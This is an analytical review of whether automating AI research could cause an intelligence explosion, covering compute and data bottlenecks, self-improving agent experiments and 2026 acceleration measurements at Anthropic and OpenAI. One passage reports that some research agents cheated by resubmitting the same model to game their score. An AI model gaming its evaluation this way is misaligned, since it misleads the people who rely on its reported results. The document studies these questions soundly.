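Even σ = 1, which sets no maximum, could be enough to stop the software loop from accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If nothing else held research back, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill also estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Multiplying r by labor's one-third share cuts it to between 0.4 and 0.6. With the paper's averages, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 1.46 times as long as the last, instead of 0.76 times.

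This adjustment assumes that better software doesn't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the loop would again accelerate if r were above 1.

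However, Davidson's argument works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of the same capability. If the experimental models have to keep up with the largest models, more efficient software improves both in the same proportion, and the number of full-size experiments doesn't change. A company could avoid this for a while by holding its largest models at the same capability and using the computing power it saves for research.

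Davidson doubts that full-size experiments are essential. He argues that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than before, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This is some evidence for his view, but the leading companies' budgets have grown enormously, and a company that increases its spending on experiments in step with its spending on training can run as many full-size experiments as before. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.

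### Is there a maximum speed?

Davidson was replying to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed out that σ between labor and capital is about 0.7 in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, unlimited AI labor could make progress only five or six times as fast as today. By Davidson's account, economists' estimates for various industries imply maximum speeds between 2 and 100 times today's. He gives several reasons not to apply them to AI research:

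- In the data behind these estimates, labor per unit of capital often varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.
- Estimates of σ are higher over long periods, perhaps because companies find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of. Fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.
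- The estimates are about more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress six times as fast as one whose researchers were all average.
- There are many ways to improve AI, and companies can concentrate on those that need the fewest large experiments.

Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, computing power would hardly affect the early stages of an explosion but could matter a lot once labor had grown by about five orders of magnitude. He tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone raises effective compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year.

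Davidson's maximum speeds assume that computing power accounts for half of research spending. If it accounts for two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the maximum speed at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to under 8. So either σ is closer to 1 than his range requires, or the maximum speed is lower than he finds believable.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the whole method because it takes today's mix of labor and computing power as its starting point. A company with today's chips but only one slow researcher could use σ = 0.7 to calculate that no amount of extra labor would make its progress more than about five times as fast. Yet real companies with the same chips obviously make progress far more than five times as fast as that researcher would.

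Greenblatt also noted that over about 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while research labor grew by three or four at most. If computing power and labor were strong complements, the extra computing power should have become almost worthless, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it as chips got cheaper, but they kept buying more.

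Davidson replied that today isn't an arbitrary starting point, because neither researchers nor computing power is nearly worthless now. Companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, and those researchers ask for more computing power. At Bob's company, by contrast, more chips would be useless. Davidson accepted that the history counts against strong complementarity between labor and raw computing power. It counts less against strong complementarity between labor and full-size experiments, since the number of those experiments has changed far less.

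Greenblatt's best argument also applies to that version. He imagines a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers think a tenth as fast as people and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. He would expect it to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if slower and weaker researchers made that much difference but faster and better ones made hardly any. This is a good reason to doubt that there is a maximum speed just above today's pace, though it doesn't prove that there is no maximum.

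Experiments could settle more of this question than further arguments about manufacturing. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful innovations they produce. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in larger ones, and training models under controlled conditions to measure how much software progress really comes from better data. The main difficulty is that only a few companies can afford tests at the scale of the largest models.

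### Tasks that only people can do

Human labor could also become the scarce input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides research into many complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If people still have to do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labor can raise research effort to only about six times what people would achieve alone. The maximum is about 370 times if they have to do a tenth of the tasks, and about 130,000 times if they have to do 1%. An explosion is therefore possible without full automation if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

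Tadepalli measures how fast the human share of the work is shrinking by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. On his central estimates, the human share is shrinking 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires. Software efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, is growing only 1.07 times as fast as required.

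Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varying inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it shows only whether AI thought can replace human thought fast enough. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, the figure is too high.

### The time it takes to train a model

With training runs of about three months, a company can train at most four leading models a year, one after another. To gain five orders of magnitude in efficiency in a year, it would have to make each model about 18 times as efficient as the one before. If training took one month, a factor of 2.6 would be enough.

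A company can use more efficient software to train an equally capable model in less time, instead of training a better one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress. Suppose that, without retraining, the pace of progress would double after every five doublings of efficiency. With retraining, it takes six, because one doubling goes into halving the training time. Progress would still accelerate, but the acceleration would take about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise double after every single doubling of efficiency, retraining would raise that to two, so it delays the most extreme scenarios much more.

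A simulation in the same note gives longer delays. The table shows how long software takes to become infinite in the model:

| Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are longer in the simulation because it starts when AI has just automated all AI research and training still takes 30 or 100 days. In the simpler calculation, companies have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up. Retraining therefore matters most if full automation comes suddenly.

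Software becomes infinite in the simulation only because training times can shrink toward zero. By Ord's theorem, a minimum training time would prevent singular growth unless models could be usefully improved without retraining from scratch. Some improvements are possible this way, since companies can give a model better tools and instructions, make it cheaper to run, or continue training it. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how far these methods can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes hold AI research back. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, and extra chips can't remove that delay.

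### Skills that come from experience

Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. AI companies have partly replaced this text with problems whose answers a program can check. Learning can be extremely fast when practice is this easy to generate. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours.

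Some AI research is like this too, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. But Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of the work depends on skills nobody has written down, such as judging which ideas are promising and coordinating dozens of projects. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help with skills for which no data exist.

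Reed thinks that collecting such data would be slow. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he would expect the recording to take months and the first attempt to fail. He thinks many such small delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, reports a similar problem. His company needs top security testers to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, and the number available to hire is limited.

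Davidson is more optimistic, arguing that much more efficient learning must be possible because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. If AI found a learning method that worked across many digital tasks, it might need only a little real-world data to master physical ones. AI systems can also gather experience in parallel. A million copies working for a day would accumulate more than 2,700 years of experience, though they would need a way to combine what each had learned.

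That experience would be less valuable if it came mostly from routine tasks. Judging new ideas well may depend on seeing the results of experiments at the edge of a field, and such experiments take computing power or time. In many other fields, AI would also have to wait for physical processes. Dwarkesh Patel, who expects rapid progress in AI research itself, suspects that models will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations to master each field.

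Reed's TSMC example is about making chips, which the software loop doesn't require. A lack of data therefore seems more likely to make that loop's results uneven than to stop it. AI could be far ahead of people at improving software but much less impressive at jobs it has had little chance to practice.

### Does friction grow with complexity?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these limits in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI has become central to building AI, but he expects each round to lose some of its gains to friction, making progress look more linear than exponential. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence.

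Lambert takes his examples from how companies train language models. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Like Naam, he doubts that running ever more agents in parallel would help much. People will also still decide which projects get computing power worth billions of dollars.

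Lambert pointed out in an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, that the systems that surpassed people by the widest margin learned in environments that contained everything relevant to the task. For the Go program AlphaGo, that environment was the game itself. Real AI research is far more complicated and gives much less clear feedback on whether a change was an improvement.

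Lambert uses Amdahl's law from computer engineering to explain why adding agents stops helping. If 10% of a job must be done in sequence, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. This is the same formula as the production function with σ = 0.5, except that sequential work replaces computing power.

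One reader replied that AI can generate almost unlimited useful training data in mathematics and code. Another, in a comment on Interconnects, asked whether the friction is permanent or will shrink as models get better at dividing up research. Lambert's case depends heavily on the answer, because if AI reduced the sequential part of the job from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 times. He gives good reasons to think some of this work is hard to divide, but he doesn't measure how quickly its share is falling.

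Allen supported the complexity brake by citing patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. That suggests diminishing returns, which r already includes. The METR researchers who worked on Cunningham and colleagues' model considered bottlenecks in data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

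## Experiments with systems that improve themselves

Researchers have built many small self-improving systems and measured how much they improve. The results depend mostly on which parts a system can change and how reliably the changes are checked.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, is the classic example of successful self-improvement. It learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program looked ahead to find better ones. Training then adjusted the network to imitate the search, and the better network made the next search stronger. Training changed only the network's numerical weights, while the search method and training program stayed fixed, and the result of every game could be determined from the rules without error. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human, but only at these games,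 where perfect play is the upper limit on skill.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change helped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round works like this:

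1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The agents could change their tools and working methods, but the language model, the test and the rules for choosing from the archive stayed fixed. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems in real code, up from 20%. Its improvements included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

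On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The larger gain on the 50 tasks is probably due in part to luck, since picking the best of many agents on a small test favors those that happened to do well on it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents couldn't help with later improvements. Its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the better agents were also better at improving agents, which makes the comparison more informative about recursive self-improvement than the scores are. In another version, each agent could build only on the latest one, and a single bad change made later progress harder. The archive of earlier agents avoided this problem. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that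 scored below their own parents.

The final agent's code also worked with other language models:

| Language model | Original agent on SWE-bench | Improved agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the experiment) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The new code helped all three models, but by very different amounts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought more improvement, and suspect further progress needs better reasoning. An agent could in principle retrain its own model, but the researchers didn't try this because it takes so much computing power.

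Later systems can change some of the parts that stayed fixed here. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This change seems sensible because the agent with the highest score today won't necessarily have the best descendants.

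### Better code for training models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. The test and the language models stay fixed during a search. AlphaEvolve found faster code for multiplying matrices, better ways to schedule work in data centers, and simpler chip circuits. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues call it the clearest example of AI's output feeding back into AI development.

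Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries made an important calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so it was helping to improve a part of itself. At 1% per round, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time, even if the gains never shrank. This calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up could never have saved more than about 5%.

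Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, applies the same idea to a small language model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a short loop in which an agent edits the model's training code and each trial is scored automatically on training loss or efficiency. The agent doing the research stays the same while the small model improves, so good results would show that AI can improve training code, but not that the improvements make the next round easier. Such loops can also run out of easy gains, as happened in the METR test that Cunningham and Shetty compared to apple picking.

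Of the 2026 results in Chen and colleagues' survey, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a closed loop. The system handled the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters, working for several weeks without human help. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, ran the training, read the results and decided what to keep. After four rounds, its model placed eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

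Partway through, the system detected that its internal test scores were reaching record highs while the outside measure was not improving. It began to treat a high internal score as evidence *against* a change. This is impressive, because a system that relies on a misleading score can keep changing itself indefinitely without getting better. But people had chosen the goal and the range of possible changes, and four rounds are too few to show whether progress was speeding up. The leaderboard also measured the trained model's performance, not whether it could have run the next round better than the system that trained it.

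### Why many loops stop improving

Self-improvement often stalls because the system judging the outputs is no better than the one producing them. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its search could find better moves than its network, and the rules of the game determined who had won. A language model that reviews its own answer may repeat the mistake that led to it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own output, levels off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often can't correct their reasoning, and revision can make it worse.

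Chen and colleagues' survey describes an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies went through ten rounds of self-criticism on four kinds of task, without any outside information. The amount of change in their answers fell by 55% over the ten rounds, and the changes were mostly rewording. A single outside check in the third round was enough to increase the amount of change again.

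A reliable judge doesn't guarantee progress either. In one study from the survey, a model learned to write code from tests that reported only whether a program worked. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests stayed accurate.

Loops can also stall because their outputs lose diversity. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's answers uses an unusual approach, and that the next model trains on 1,000 of those answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the approach, which would leave the next model with no example to learn from. Over many generations, more and more rare approaches disappear. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Models that invent their own practice problems similarly tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn a reward. Mixing in real data helps, but nobody has established the minimum amount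 needed.

Finally, a loop may stall because the underlying model never changes. One study in the survey compared 34 ways of getting better answers from fixed models, such as having several copies debate. The largest gain was 7.1 percentage points, and it took about 20 times as much computation. In another study, written guides to various skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points when people wrote them, but had no measurable effect when language models did.

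These results are good evidence that loops with a weak judge or an unchanging model level off. They are much weaker evidence of a ceiling on AI as a whole, because AI companies regularly replace the model and collect new data. A loop that stalls with one model may start improving again with the next.

### Whole research projects

Much AI research cannot be scored automatically. To test whether agents can do such research, Kirgis and colleagues designed "shadow evaluations". They gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results as if for a top AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on.

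The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and graphics chips for experiments. It could choose its own methods but could not change the question, the budget or the underlying model. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing almost every technical fault on their own. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' own starting ideas. But they gave up on these ideas after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time defending the conclusion that nothing would work. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget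 unspent.

A lack of criticism wasn't the problem. Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. So a loop can stall even when the judge is right, if the producer can't turn criticism into a better plan. (Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.)

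Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they published the reviews and logs, and when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw mostly the same failures. They couldn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. Both models they tested are now out of date.

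The results are evidence against the idea that agents like these could take over all of AI research. They are weaker evidence against a self-improvement loop, because Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions. If most of that progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents could contribute a great deal without being able to write a good paper.

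### Ten problems with a score

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten measurable faults of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model.

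Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. Its score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over several benchmarks. The agents could change the training method and the data, but they couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

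The best methods reduced all ten faults, even on a benchmark unknown to the agents, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost about $130 to run for that long, not counting the cost of chips. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

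The contest was uneven because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Choosing the highest of so many scores inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through measurement error, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Good results on the unseen benchmark show that the gains weren't just luck, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the study as a direct comparison of people and AI. The results may reflect the value of quick, cheap tests as much as the quality of the agents' ideas.

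Of the agents' proposals for reducing flattery, 98% used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, though. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% in an audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

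So a model can usefully help train a stronger one, which a series of ever-better models would require. But this training was meant to improve the model's behavior, not its research ability. The experiment also covered only one step in such a series, and didn't test whether the improved model would be better at training the next one.

Rounds may also take longer as the problems get harder. Some faults might appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. In 48 hours, an agent can complete up to 96 half-hour training runs in sequence, but only one two-day experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that progress on alignment could therefore fall behind progress on abilities that are easier to test.

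### Choosing what to try

An AI system that ran its own research would also have to decide which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgment with 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, and models had to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

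With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been close to guessing. The human score also somewhat overstates how well researchers do, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers had felt confident and had given clearly different scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

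TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers from 2026. The models found the right topics but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these weren't generally good ideas that people had overlooked.

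In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had agents propose and rank experiments, then tried to run them all. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the first experiment each agent wrote down. These agents could propose plenty of worthwhile experiments, so the harder part was knowing which to run when computing power is scarce.

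Models do much better at choosing experiments once someone has given them a problem and a score. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight AI research tasks. A model or human expert chose the experiments, and the same AI coder ran them all, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. If this carried over to AI companies, it would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, because better choices would get the same results with less computing.

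Jaffe and Sherburn also found different trends in how fast AI improves something and how far it gets. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency at reaching a given score has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, measured relative to the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. All eight tasks had quick feedback and easily checked results, so the trends may not hold for research without a clear score.

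## Measurements inside AI companies in 2026

Experiments with small systems can't show how much AI speeds up research at the companies that build the leading models. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal data, and OpenAI released a record of how well its models predict text.

People cite this evidence for three claims: that AI progress has sped up, that AI caused the speed-up, and that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Each of the first two can be true without the next. A company could speed up by hiring people and buying chips, and AI could double the pace of research once without ever doubling it again.

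### Is progress faster?

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Its researchers had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They studied training data, staff surveys and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

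The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each test a difficulty and each model an ability, and a model's expected result depends on the gap between them. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models have taken tests from both sets. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

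To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores against time and fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The speed-up is the later slope divided by the earlier one. For the period since October 2025, METR reports a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The later line rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen by about 15. Anthropic has therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

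The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi points out that, with only the public models, someone could argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

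A single jump raises all later scores by the same amount, while a steeper slope raises them by a growing amount. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a combination of the two also fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If this fit is right, progress is still faster than before, but the lasting part of the speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

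METR also warns that Anthropic's starting rate, its growth between 2023 and 2025, could have been unusually low, and that the index favors tasks with easily checked answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. A company closing a gap can improve faster than the field, but only until it catches up.

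### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. A model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

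In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses for the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The last column below converts some of them into probabilities, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
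| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed these data for METR, again by fitting two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier period includes a long stall. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but thezvi notes that their losses differed little. OpenAI's models improved enormously over those years, mainly by learning to reason step by step, which loss doesn't measure. Before the stall, loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, within about a year. Since February, it has fallen at most about twice as fast as that.

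Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports this concern, doubts it but thinks it's possible, since OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes fewer and longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, this would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the later break. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, because it came about two years earlier.

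Microsoft has since tested one of its own models on the same sample with the same tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's models score well only because they trained on similar company code, at least for losses down to that level.

Ability doesn't necessarily grow seven times as fast when loss falls seven times as fast. Some of the text is unpredictable, so loss has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 20% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.6, but 8% if it is 0.3.

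The Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar measure called MCI show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark can write pages of reasoning, so a model that predicts better may not score proportionately better.

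The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good for Anthropic's benchmark scores and OpenAI's pretraining, but weaker for AI as a whole.

### Is AI the cause?

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to its use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If it is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.18 times as fast as before.

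The public argument for this relies largely on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It also found interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Employees mostly described AI as an assistant, not an independent researcher. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

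An argument by elimination is only as strong as its list of alternatives, and computing power for training isn't the only other input. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of it came from AI. METR had access to staff numbers, but readers can't see how it weighed them.

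Better training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four public measures of ability accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for Mythos's high scores when the model appeared in the spring. He found AI-assisted research less plausible than other explanations, such as Anthropic having trained a much larger model. METR's later finding on computing power counts against larger models as an explanation for the whole year's progress. But using Mythos can't have caused any jump that appeared with its release, because Anthropic's researchers had only weaker models to help them build it.

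OpenAI attributes much less of its acceleration to AI. In a footnote, Pachocki says the steep fall in loss came mostly from long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent from automation. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Public information about the company supports this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas that had accumulated, and then scaled up quickly with computing power it hadn't been able to use. AI may have helped, but the timing can be explained without it.

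### Why self-reports and code counts say little

Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

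People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that today's models slow people down.

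Productivity multiples are also easy to misunderstand. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly interprets an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. By that standard, writing code 12 times as fast doesn't by itself make someone 12 times as productive.

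Even a true twelvefold gain might speed up the company's research by much less. Suppose that labor accounts for a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution is 1. Research would then be about 2.3 times as fast (12^(1/3)). By the same formula, a fourfold gain would make it 1.6 times as fast and a twentyfold gain 2.7 times. All three results fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the polls barely narrow that range.

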